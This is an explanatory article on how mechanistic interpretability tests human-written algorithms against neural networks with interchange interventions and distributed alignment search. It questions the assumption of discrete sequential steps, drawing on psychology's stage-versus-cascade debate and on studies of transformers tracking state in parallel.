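# The assumption of discrete sequential steps in human-written hypotheses about neural networks

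## How is a human-written algorithm tested against a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In one common method, a researcher writes down a procedure that would solve the network's task (a human-written algorithm) as a guess at what the network does, then runs experiments on the network's internal state to test that guess. These procedures tend to compute a few intermediate results one after another, each with a definite value. The assumption of discrete sequential steps is that the network's own computation divides up in the same way. The network may instead build up many partial results in parallel, refining each gradually over many layers. An experiment designed around steps could then fail outright or return a middling score that is hard to interpret.

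### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or symbols. The prompt "2+3+4=" has six tokens: three numbers, two plus signs and an equals sign. At each token's position, the network starts with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and a last operation turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use because it takes little compute to study, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

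In each layer, attention moves information from the vectors at some positions to the vector at another. In GPT-style models, attention cannot use later positions, so when the prompt is a sum of X, Y and Z, the vector at Y's position can receive information about X but not Z. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

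Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. With $h_0$ for the embedding and $\delta_i$ for what layer $i$ adds, the stream after layer $L$ is

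$$h_L = h_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_L .$$

Two properties of the residual stream matter for testing algorithms. First, information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so several layers can contribute to one quantity, and nothing in the architecture marks when that quantity is complete. Second, the stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating the whole vector space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it in the same way, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning of its own.

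Some newer models depart from the plain sum. *GHC* (2026) describes designs with several parallel streams, and several recent large language models have adopted a simplified version of these designs. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews a design in which each block weights the stored updates by their content instead of adding them equally. The GPT-2 and BERT models in the experiments below have the ordinary single stream.

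### An algorithm as a causal model

Comparing an algorithm with a network requires describing both in a common form, which causal models provide. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value, and all variables downstream are then recomputed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a very large causal model whose variables are the activations of its neurons. It places human-written algorithms at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between a description of inputs and outputs and the low-level detail of the machinery.

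Take the task of adding three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. The obvious procedure has two lines:

$$P = X + Y, \qquad O = P + Z .$$

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced their method with the example of adding three numbers, reasoning that a human might add the first two and then the third. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it did these sums perfectly, then tested this algorithm and several alternatives on it.

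Here P is an intermediate variable, a whole number from 2 to 20. If someone sets P to 14 by hand while Z is 4, the output O becomes 18, whatever X and Y are. Most of the hypothesis is the claim that X and Y affect O only through P.

To connect the algorithm to the network, an alignment matches each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network's internal state and maps the states of that part to the variable's values. For P, the part might be the vector at the second plus sign after layer 6. It might also span all positions. Pîslar and colleagues searched the whole stream at a given layer, which had six positions of 768 numbers each. An alignment discards much of the network's detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging the remaining ones into groups, and merging the many numerical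 states of each group into the few values of the algorithm's variable.

What has to survive this simplification is the effect of interventions. Write $N$ for the network, $A$ for the algorithm, $\tau$ for the translation of network states into the algorithm's values, and $\omega$ for the matching translation of interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network when, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

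$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big) .$$

One can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result, but the network may have far more internal connections than the algorithm.

### The interchange intervention

Setting P to 14 is easy in the algorithm but not in the network, because nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations stands for 14, if any does. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by running the network on a second input for which P is 14 and using the activations that result.

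Suppose the base input is 2+3+4, with P = 5 and output 9, and the source input is 8+6+1, with P = 14 and output 15. In the algorithm, replacing the base's P with the source's gives 14 + 4 = 18. To test the network, researchers first run it on the source input and record the values of the part aligned with P. They then run it on the base input, overwrite that part with the recorded values when the computation reaches it, and let the later layers continue. An output of 18 supports the hypothesis that this part plays the role of P. The network is unlikely to output 18 for an unrelated reason, because 18 is not the correct answer to either sum.

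Other possibilities lead to other outputs for the same pair of inputs:

| What the swapped part carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| X alone | 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 |
| Y alone | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 |
| Z alone | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| X + Z | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| the whole sum | 15 |
| nothing that affects the output | 9 |

This pair distinguishes X + Y from every alternative in the table, but it doesn't distinguish all the alternatives from each other. For example, a part that carries Y + Z would give the same result as a part that does nothing. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment over many pairs. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs.

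The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs $(b, s)$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b) = A_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) \,\Big] .$$

$\Pi$ is the part of the network aligned with P, and $\Pi(s)$ is its state when the network runs on the source. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means every intervention had the predicted result.

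The right baseline for IIA is usually above zero. In the addition task, a swap that has no effect still matches the prediction whenever base and source have the same P, which happens in about 6.7% of pairs when the numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. On a yes-or-no task the baseline is usually near 0.5, so an IIA of 0.6 is only weak evidence for the algorithm.

IIA is a stricter measure than ordinary task accuracy, which is the special case in which base and source are the same input. A post by researchers at the Stanford AI Lab explains that a network can answer every question correctly and still score below 1 because its solution is unsystematic relative to the algorithm. IIA is also stricter than probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a small separate model to predict P from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present,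 but the network may not use it. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no influence on the output.

Still, IIA compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score ignores the algorithm's variables, rules and causal graph except for the output they produce under intervention. Scores well between the floor and 1 are also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm is mostly right if 70% of interventions succeed, or whether it could be a thoroughly misleading account of the network. A single average cannot answer that question, and even a high average can be misleading.

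### Looking beyond single neurons

An interchange intervention must act on a specific part of the network. Early work aligned each variable in the algorithm with its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groupings one by one. That search is slow and can miss a variable that the network does represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a variable can be missed, using a network with two hidden neurons.

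The network computes "p and q" from inputs coded as 0 for false and 1 for true. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so that the neurons hold

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q ,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores p in one place and q in another and then combines them, with $h_1$ as the place for p. Take "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source. In the algorithm, p becomes true, q was true already, and the output is "true". In the network, the swap raises $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. The total of 1.54 falls short of 1.8, and the network answers "false".

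The hypothesis appears to have failed only because of the choice of axes. Each variable is spread across both neurons, and rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, one exactly equal to p and the other to q. Swapping the first of these produces "true", as predicted, and every other case also matches its prediction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns such a rotation from data. Let $h_b$ be the network's vector of $n$ numbers at the chosen place when it runs on the base, and $h_s$ the vector at the same place for the source. Let $R$ be a matrix of $k$ rows that are perpendicular to each other and of length one, so that $Rh$ lists the coordinates of $h$ along $k$ learned directions. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

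$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}\big(R\,h_s - R\,h_b\big) .$$

This replaces the base's components along those $k$ directions with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. If $k$ equals $n$, the formula replaces the whole vector.

To find $R$, the researcher minimises the mismatch between the network's output after the swap and the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\min_R \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \text{CE}\Big(N_{h \leftarrow h'}(b),\; A_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b)\Big) .$$

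CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives low probability to the predicted answer. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ in small steps that reduce the sum. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen; only the proposed location of P changes. The researcher must still choose the layer, the positions and the number of directions. Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 directions and found stable results. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single direction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviews these tools and describes a variant, boundless DAS, that also learns the number of directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to arithmetic in larger models from Meta's Llama family.

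DAS can achieve a much higher IIA than a search over individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. An exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of 0.60 at best, where chance is about 0.50. DAS reached 1.00, but when the researchers converted its learned alignment to the nearest set of individual neurons, the best score was 0.73. Researchers who tested only individual neurons would therefore have rejected an algorithm that, by this measure, describes the network perfectly.

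Individual neurons are sometimes worth examining. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. This result applies to neurons inside the MLPs, whereas DAS usually operates on the residual stream, whose coordinates have no similar special status. The result also doesn't establish whether any single neuron holds the particular variable a researcher is looking for.

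### Where the algorithms come from

The search for an alignment can be automatic, but the algorithm usually comes from a person who has thought about the task. Geiger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that candidates could come from linguistics and cognitive science, and cognitive scientists widely assume the algorithm for hierarchical equality. In the group's main experiment, networks had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A tree-shaped logical procedure had generated the correct labels, and the researchers tested two networks for simplified versions of that same procedure. They found parts of the tree in a version of the language model BERT, which reached 88% accuracy, but no sign of it in an older type of network, which reached 46%.

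In all of these cases the researcher fixed the variables and their order before looking inside the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes the full algorithm as a typical prerequisite for the causal experiment. This is a reasonable way to begin, since predicting the result of an intervention requires a model. But the algorithm that seems obvious to a person reflects the structure of the task and the habits of people who solve it, and a network trained only on inputs and correct outputs is not trained to share those habits.

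A network's good performance on a task does not show which algorithm it uses. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, if only because one can always add useless operations. Even without these, there are several natural ways to compute the sum: X + Y first, Y + Z first, X + Z first, or all three numbers at once. Li and colleagues give an example from logic. The formula "(a and b) or c" always has the same truth value as "(a or c) and (b or c)", but only the first involves computing "a and b". They trained GPT-2 small on inputs and outputs that fit both formulas equally well, so that only its internal state could show which formula, if either, it had learned.

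*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment, in which image classifiers were trained on handwritten digits whose ink colour always tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit so that its colour no longer matched its shape, the networks' answers conflicted with the shape in 26% of cases. More images of the original kind could not have revealed this. The paper proves more generally that if the situations that would distinguish the candidate causal models never occur, a learner that only observes cannot reduce its error about interventions below some positive minimum, however much data it collects.

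Testing those classifiers on a new kind of image could at least expose them. No such input exists for the sum, because (X + Y) + Z and X + (Y + Z) are equal for all numbers. Only an intervention inside the network can distinguish them, and it does so by comparing hypotheses that someone has already written down. The guarantee for Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure holds if the true system is among the candidates, and the same condition applies here. Hypotheses that add X and Y first, Y and Z first, or X and Z first all complete a partial sum before adding the last number, so comparing the three doesn't test whether the network computes a partial sum first.

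## What is assumed when a computation is written as a series of steps?

The two-line algorithm for the three-number sum, $P = X + Y$ and then $O = P + Z$, contains at least five hypotheses, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

### Five separate claims

*Few variables* means that a small number of intermediate results carry everything that matters. In the sum, X and Y must affect the output only through P. *Discrete values* means that P is always a whole number. *One place* means that P is in an identifiable part of the network, such as the vector at the second plus sign after layer 6, or a few directions within that vector.

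*Completion before use* is the assumption that P reaches its final value before anything adds Z to it. Suppose that, for 8+6+4, the network's estimate of P is 9, then 12, then 14 in three successive layers, and its estimate of the output O follows one layer behind at 13, 16 and 18. The answer is right, and O always depends on P, but the network uses P before finishing it.

*The same order for every input* means that the network adds X and Y first, whatever the numbers are. People don't always do this. Given 8+6+4, many would add 6 and 4 first because they make 10.

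These claims are logically independent. For each one, there is a system that adds correctly and violates only that claim:

| Assumption violated | How the system adds |
|---|---|
| Few variables | Thirty yes-or-no units, ten for each number, register whether the number is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. The output is the count of units that are on. |
| Discrete values | A voltage represents P and may settle at 13.8 or 14.1 for 8+6. The system waits for it to settle, adds Z and rounds the total. |
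| One place | The system writes P to three separate locations. The last step uses the value that at least two of them share. |
| Completion before use | P counts up in whole numbers from 0 to 14, and O rises along with it from the first count. |
| Same order | The system adds Y and Z first if they make 10, and otherwise adds X and Y first. |

In the system with three copies, overwriting any one of them changes nothing, because the other two outvote it. A researcher could treat all three locations together as the place for P. But if researchers keep enlarging the place in this way, it eventually includes the whole network, and the claim is then empty.

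"Gradual" is ambiguous because it can mean that a value changes continuously or that operations overlap in time. The voltage changes continuously, but O starts only after it settles, whereas the counter changes in discrete steps while O is already running. Both systems are sequential in structure, because P feeds O and O never feeds P.

### What the formalism requires

Causal models are less restricted than the two-line algorithm suggests. They can have any number of variables, and the values need not be discrete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reduces a small neural network with thirteen real-valued variables to a circuit of seven yes-or-no variables for the hierarchical equality task. The discrete values come from the circuit chosen as the hypothesis.

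The model is assumed, for simplicity, to be acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself through a loop. This gives the variables a partial order, which ranks some pairs of variables and leaves others unranked. In hierarchical equality, the final comparison depends on checking each of two pairs of inputs for equality, but neither check depends on the other. A system could do them in either order or simultaneously. Writing the computation as a series of steps puts one check first, which imposes a total order, where every pair of variables is ranked.

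Palmer and Kimchi point out in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition* that a program must be complete to run, so a psychologist who simulates the mind on a computer has to specify far more than the theory needs. The psychologist must then say which parts of the program are claims about the mind and which are programming detail. A researcher who tests a written algorithm on a neural network has to make the same distinction.

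An arrow from P to O means that O depends on P, not that P is finished first. But each variable has only one value per run, so a single variable P cannot describe an estimate that changes from layer to layer. The researcher can instead give the model a separate variable for each layer's estimate ($P_1$, $P_2$, $P_3$ and so on). Geiger and colleagues mention a similar method for systems with loops, which one can sometimes unroll through time. The model can therefore represent overlapping computation, but the researcher has to think to include it.

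The formalism also allows the order to vary. A rule can treat cases differently, such as "add Y and Z if they make 10, otherwise add X and Y", as long as another variable keeps track of the number left over. Researchers who write only the two lines are therefore assuming a fixed order that the formalism doesn't require.

The assumption that each variable has its own place in the network is the hardest to avoid. In the basic form of abstraction, the parts of the network matched to different variables can't overlap. Geiger and colleagues loosen this by letting the researcher first redescribe the network in new coordinates, as DAS does with a rotation. To show how far such redescription can go, they give a circuit for hierarchical equality that has a variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the final answer, but none for whether the second pair matches. That value can still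 be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree. Intervening on the algorithm's variables then requires changing the circuit's rules as well as its stored values. They ask whether anyone would want to say that such a circuit implements the original algorithm.

### The dispute over stages in psychology

Psychologists have argued about similar assumptions since the nineteenth century, mostly using reaction times as evidence. *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) traces the debate to the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders. In 1868 Donders compared a simple task, with one stimulus and one response, to a choice task in which each stimulus had its own response. The extra time in the choice task was supposed to be the time needed to identify the stimulus and select a response. A third task, in which people responded to one stimulus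 and ignored the rest, was meant to separate identification from selection.

The subtraction is valid only if the mental processes follow one another without overlap and if adding a process leaves the others unchanged. Laboratories obtained inconsistent estimates, and in 1893 Oswald Külpe published a critique that put the method out of favor for decades.

Saul Sternberg revived the search for stages in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) with a method that didn't require adding or removing a process. The additive-factor method makes existing processes slower and looks at how the delays combine. Suppose that blurring a symbol slows only its recognition, and that lengthening a memorized list slows only the search through memory. If recognition ends before the search begins, the total time is the sum of the two durations, and each change adds its own delay whether or not the other is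 present. Write $T_{00}$ for the mean reaction time with neither change, $T_{10}$ and $T_{01}$ for one change alone, and $T_{11}$ for both. Then

$$T_{11} - T_{10} - T_{01} + T_{00} = 0 .$$

Two changes that slow the same stage would usually interact, meaning that their combined effect would differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Sternberg's memory experiments, the visual quality of the display, the length of the list and the probability of each response had additive effects on reaction time, which suggested at least three stages. Meyer and colleagues list the assumptions behind this inference: the stages don't overlap, each factor affects only its own stage, and each stage passes on an all-or-none result whose quality doesn't vary with the factors. The first means that each stage finishes before the next uses its result, and the third means that the values passed on are discrete.

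The method also assumes a single chain of processes. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended it to partial orders using a technique for scheduling projects. If two checks run at the same time and take 100 and 60 milliseconds, delaying the shorter one by 30 milliseconds does not change the total time. Concurrent processes therefore produce characteristic interactions in the reaction times, which researchers can use to partly reconstruct the schedule.

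### How a cascade imitates stages

A more basic challenge came from James McClelland, whose cascade model of 1979 dropped the assumption that one process finishes before the next begins. All processes operate continuously, and each passes on information as it becomes available. Each unit at level $i$ has an activation $a_i$, which moves toward its current input $u_i$ at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

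$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = k_i\,(u_i - a_i) .$$

The input is a weighted sum of the activations one level below, so it keeps changing as that level responds. The person responds when activation at the last level crosses a threshold that varies randomly from trial to trial.

McClelland found that in a system without discrete stages, factors affecting the rates of two different processes should have additive effects on reaction time, while factors affecting the rate of the same process should tend to interact. Such a system would therefore not behave like a single large stage, in which every factor interacts with every other. Sternberg's method would find the same pattern in it as in a system with discrete stages.

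A chain of three processes shows why. Let $\tau_i = 1/k_i$ be the time constant of process $i$, so that a slower process has a larger $\tau_i$, and let $\tau_1$ be the largest of the three. A constant signal arrives at time zero. The distance between the last level and its final value is then a sum of three decaying exponentials, and after a while only the slowest still matters. The time $T$ at which the last level reaches a fraction $c$ of its final value is approximately

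$$T \approx \tau_1 \left[\, \ln\frac{1}{1-c} + \ln\frac{1}{1-\tau_2/\tau_1} + \ln\frac{1}{1-\tau_3/\tau_1} \,\right] .$$

Since $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ appear in separate terms, slowing both processes costs the sum of the two separate delays. With $\tau_1$ at 200 milliseconds and a threshold at 80% of the final value, the full equations give these response times:

| | $\tau_3$ = 30 ms | $\tau_3$ = 50 ms |
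|---|---|---|
| $\tau_2$ = 40 ms | 399 ms | 424 ms |
| $\tau_2$ = 60 ms | 425 ms | 450 ms |

Slowing the second process adds 26 milliseconds in either column, and slowing the third adds 25 in either row. If two factors both act on the second process, each multiplying $\tau_2$ by 1.5, either factor alone adds 26 milliseconds, but together they add 68. A researcher could correctly infer from this pattern which factors share a process, but not that the processes overlap, even though all three are active from the start in this example. If the slowest process comes first in the chain, it has reached only 86% of its final level when the response occurs at 399 milliseconds.

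In a cascade, an interaction also doesn't show that two factors share a stage. A factor may lower the final level of activation instead of the speed. With the threshold fixed, this raises $c$, and the formula multiplies the term containing $c$ by $\tau_1$. Such a factor therefore interacts with one that slows the slowest process, even if the two act on different processes.

Equations other than McClelland's can produce the same imitation. Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, found additive mean reaction times in many models with overlapping stages, including some with thresholds, nonlinear activation or information divided into discrete packets. *Neural network simulation of a discrete model of continuous effects* argues that discrete and continuous models are formally equivalent, because the same neural network with variable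 thresholds can represent both.

### What survived of the evidence for stages

In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, Sternberg (2013) accepts that additive effects support the existence of stages but do not imply it. He adds that every alternative to stages so far shown to produce additivity also contains functionally distinct processes, each influenced by its own factor. Additivity is therefore still good evidence that separate processes exist, but weaker evidence that one ends before the next begins. Sternberg rejects a model by Stafford and Gurney that was supposed to produce additivity from a single process. In their simulation of naming the color of a printed word, additivity required the extra time added by a conflicting word to be the same at every color saturation, but it varied between 1.00 and 1.77 in the model's time units.

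Stages and a cascade can both produce additive mean reaction times, as McClelland had shown, but the variances and distributions of those times can help distinguish the two models. If stages don't overlap and their durations are statistically independent, the variances should add up as well as the means. In 1993, Roberts and Sternberg used variances and whole distributions to compare the models, and the results of four quite different experiments favored stages.

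Experiments by Charles Eriksen and colleagues suggested instead that people start preparing a response before they finish identifying a stimulus. In their flanker task, people respond to a central target and try to ignore the items beside it. Recordings of muscle activity showed that the flankers influenced the movement throughout its course. If people finished identifying the target before preparing a response, the flankers should have delayed the movement without affecting its execution.

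This is evidence that the processes overlap, but not necessarily that the information is continuous. Meyer and colleagues contrast the cascade with a model Jeff Miller proposed in 1982, in which the recognition process sends a separate packet for each basic feature of the stimulus. Preparation can begin when the first packet arrives, before recognition is complete, even though each packet is discrete. In 1988 Miller distinguished three questions: whether the information is discrete or continuous, whether a process transforms it abruptly or gradually, and whether the process passes on the result all at once or bit by bit. A process may work gradually on a continuous quantity and still pass on its result only at the end, as the adding system with the voltage does.

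Whether processing is staged may also depend on the situation. In reading aloud, a degraded display slows people more on rare words than on common ones, but the effects of degradation and word frequency become additive when the list also contains made-up words. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, tried to reproduce both patterns in a computer model of reading, using the same set of words. The model could not account for the full human pattern, with or without feedback between its levels. They propose that readers use staged processing in some contexts and cascaded processing in others. If so, a flow diagram showing only one of these arrangements would be correct for only some lists.

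Later researchers looked for stages in recordings made before the response. Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, estimated the number and duration of stages in a memory task from electrical activity at the scalp. Researchers can examine artificial networks much more closely, but an interchange intervention can still make a cascade look like a staged process. For example, the network whose estimate of P for 8+6 grows from 9 to 12 to 14 might have an estimate for 2+3 that goes from 4 to 5 and stays there, with each layer adding its own correction. Copying the third-layer estimate from 8+6+1 into 2+3+4 gives an output of 14 + 4 = 18, as the two-line algorithm predicts. Copying the first-layer estimate gives 10 + 4 = 14, because the later layers add only 1 to the copied 9. A researcher who tested only the third layer would conclude that the network finishes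 computing P before using it, although it had already been adding Z to unfinished estimates.

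## Why might a trained network compute in parallel instead?

A person adding up a column of numbers can take as many steps as the column needs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each input passes through them once. If every layer performed one step, a task with 100 steps would need 100 layers. But each layer updates every token position at the same time, with hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) notes that a transformer may have as few as six layers while its input can be thousands of tokens long.

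The limit applies to a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning feeds each new token back in as input, so it can take more steps by writing more. Most of the networks discussed below had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

The residual stream also lets a network easily build up a result from many small contributions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers of large language models do similar work and probably reduce error by averaging, as with repeated noisy measurements. Two groups of layers still have different functions when models complete factual statements, and the averaging may happen within each group.

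The usual training objective scores only the final output, so it doesn't discourage parallel computation. A network that adds X, Y and Z gets the same score for the same answer whether or not it computes X + Y as an intermediate step.

### Composing eight operations

Suppose someone shuffles a row of cups eight times, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Write $a_1, \dots, a_8$ for the shuffles, and $a_1a_2$ for the single shuffle that has the same effect as $a_1$ followed by $a_2$. The obvious procedure is a loop that keeps a running result and adds one shuffle at a time. But composition is associative, meaning that $(a_1a_2)a_3 = a_1(a_2a_3)$, so one can group the shuffles in any way that keeps them in order. A balanced tree composes neighboring pairs, then pairs of pairs:

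| Round | Loop | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1a_2$ | $a_1a_2$, $a_3a_4$, $a_5a_6$, $a_7a_8$ |
| 2 | $a_1a_2a_3$ | $a_1 \cdots a_4$, $a_5 \cdots a_8$ |
| 3 | $a_1 \cdots a_4$ | $a_1 \cdots a_8$ |
| 4 | $a_1 \cdots a_5$ | finished |
| 5 | $a_1 \cdots a_6$ | |
| 6 | $a_1 \cdots a_7$ | |
| 7 | $a_1 \cdots a_8$ | |

Both procedures perform seven compositions, but the tree finishes in three rounds because it does four in the first, two in the second and one in the third. For 1,024 shuffles, the loop takes 1,023 rounds and the tree takes 10.

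The two procedures have different intermediate variables. The tree computes $a_5 \cdots a_8$, the combined effect of the last four shuffles, which the loop never computes. This combined effect is a rule such as "the left cup goes to the middle", and it doesn't specify which cup is on the left. The tree never computes the running state after the fifth shuffle, which the loop needs, so a researcher who looked for that state in a network that uses the tree would not find it, even though everything the network computes is exact.

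Many experiments require the arrangement after every shuffle, which calls for overlapping trees. After round $l$, position $t$ holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ shuffles up to and including shuffle $t$, or of all of them if there are fewer. The network now computes the state after the fifth shuffle, but only in round 3, at the same time as the state after the eighth, so the state after the eighth cannot depend on it. Overlapping trees need 17 compositions (seven, six and four in the three rounds) instead of seven, but wide layers can handle the extra work.

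Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, construct networks of both kinds. A recurrent network, which updates one internal state as it reads each input, composes $k$ operations in $k$ steps. A multilayer network composes them in $\log_2 k$ layers. They also show what happens with too little depth. A network with a single hidden layer has to combine all the inputs at once, and its width must then grow exponentially with $k$. To add $k$ numbers on a clock face with $p$ hours, their construction uses

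$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\,\lfloor p/2 \rfloor$$

hidden neurons. With ten hours on the clock, that is 5,760 neurons for eight numbers and about 2.8 million for sixteen.

A proof that the tree fits into a network doesn't show that training will find it. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), the task is to compose $k$ permutations given in the input, alternating with $k$ hidden ones that the network must learn. A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can do this, because each layer after the first doubles the length of the chains it has composed. But if the training data contain only full-length chains, any learner in a broad class that includes a standard model of gradient descent needs exponentially many examples or an exponential amount of computation. Adding shorter chains to the data removes this obstacle. So training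 on correct answers to hard problems alone may not be enough to teach a network a parallel algorithm.

### Shortcuts for simulating automata

The cup task is a special case of simulating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t) .$$

A light switch is an automaton with two states and the inputs "toggle" and "do nothing". Applying its rule to one symbol at a time takes $T$ steps for $T$ symbols. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than $T$. They prove the following bounds for an automaton with $n$ states, where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most proportional to".

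| Automaton | Depth of a transformer that simulates it | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any | $O(\log T)$ | MLP width $O(n^2)$ |
| Solvable | $O(n^2 \log n)$, whatever the length | width at least exponential in $n$ in the construction; MLP width also grows with $T$ |
| Steps left and right on a line of $n$ squares with walls | 2 | MLP width $O(T)$; the network must be able to take maxima |
| Not solvable | no constant depth is enough | holds for width polynomial in $T$ and numbers of $O(\log T)$ bits, unless $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$ |

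An automaton is solvable, roughly, if one can build it from counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can reset. Tracking arbitrary shuffles is solvable for three or four objects but not for five. The condition in the last row is that two classes of parallel computation, one with constant depth and one with logarithmic depth, are equal, which researchers generally believe is false.

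The logarithmic bound comes from combining the inputs in a tree. Each input symbol defines a map from every possible state to the next state, and the network composes these maps in pairs, then composes the results in pairs, until one map remains. Its intermediate quantities are therefore maps, while a researcher would naturally look for states. The light switch has an even shorter solution, in which one attention layer adds up all the toggles at once and an MLP checks whether the total is odd. A person following the rule would flip one bit repeatedly without computing the total.

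To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton with finitely many states. The networks saw at most a million of at least $2^{100}$ possible sequences, so memorization can't explain this accuracy. Networks with so few layers also can't have reached it by computing one step per layer, but the researchers do not claim that the networks implement their constructions.

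On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when a test sequence contained a number of toggles that had been rare in training. A network that counts the toggles and then converts the count to odd or even would fail in this way, but one that flips a bit at each toggle should not be affected by the total. Recurrent networks showed no such drop, and neither did transformers trained to write out each state in turn.

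### How trained networks track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the networks' activations to distinguish the loop from the tree. They trained language models to report the arrangement of three or five objects after every operation in sequences of 100 operations. They then changed the first operation, ran the model on the altered sequence, and restored the original activations at one layer for the first $t$ positions. If the original answer returned, the activations at those positions still carried the information needed to produce it.

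In a loop, the effect of the first operation moves one position to the right per layer, so the stretch that must be restored also grows by one position per layer. In a tree, that stretch doubles with each layer. A probe for the correct state gives a second test. The share of positions where it succeeds should grow in proportion to the layer number if the network uses a loop, and double with each layer if it uses a tree.

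Every model that Li and colleagues analyzed in detail showed the doubling pattern, in one of two versions. Some models appeared to use the tree alone. Others first computed the parity of the arrangement (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach it), which a few layers can do for all positions at once, and worked out the rest with a tree. The order of the training data alone could determine which version a model learned. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They also found no models that tracked three objects in a constant number of layers, although such a solution exists, so training did not produce the shallowest algorithm. They caution that a model using either algorithm must show the corresponding patterns, but that showing them doesn't prove the model uses that algorithm.

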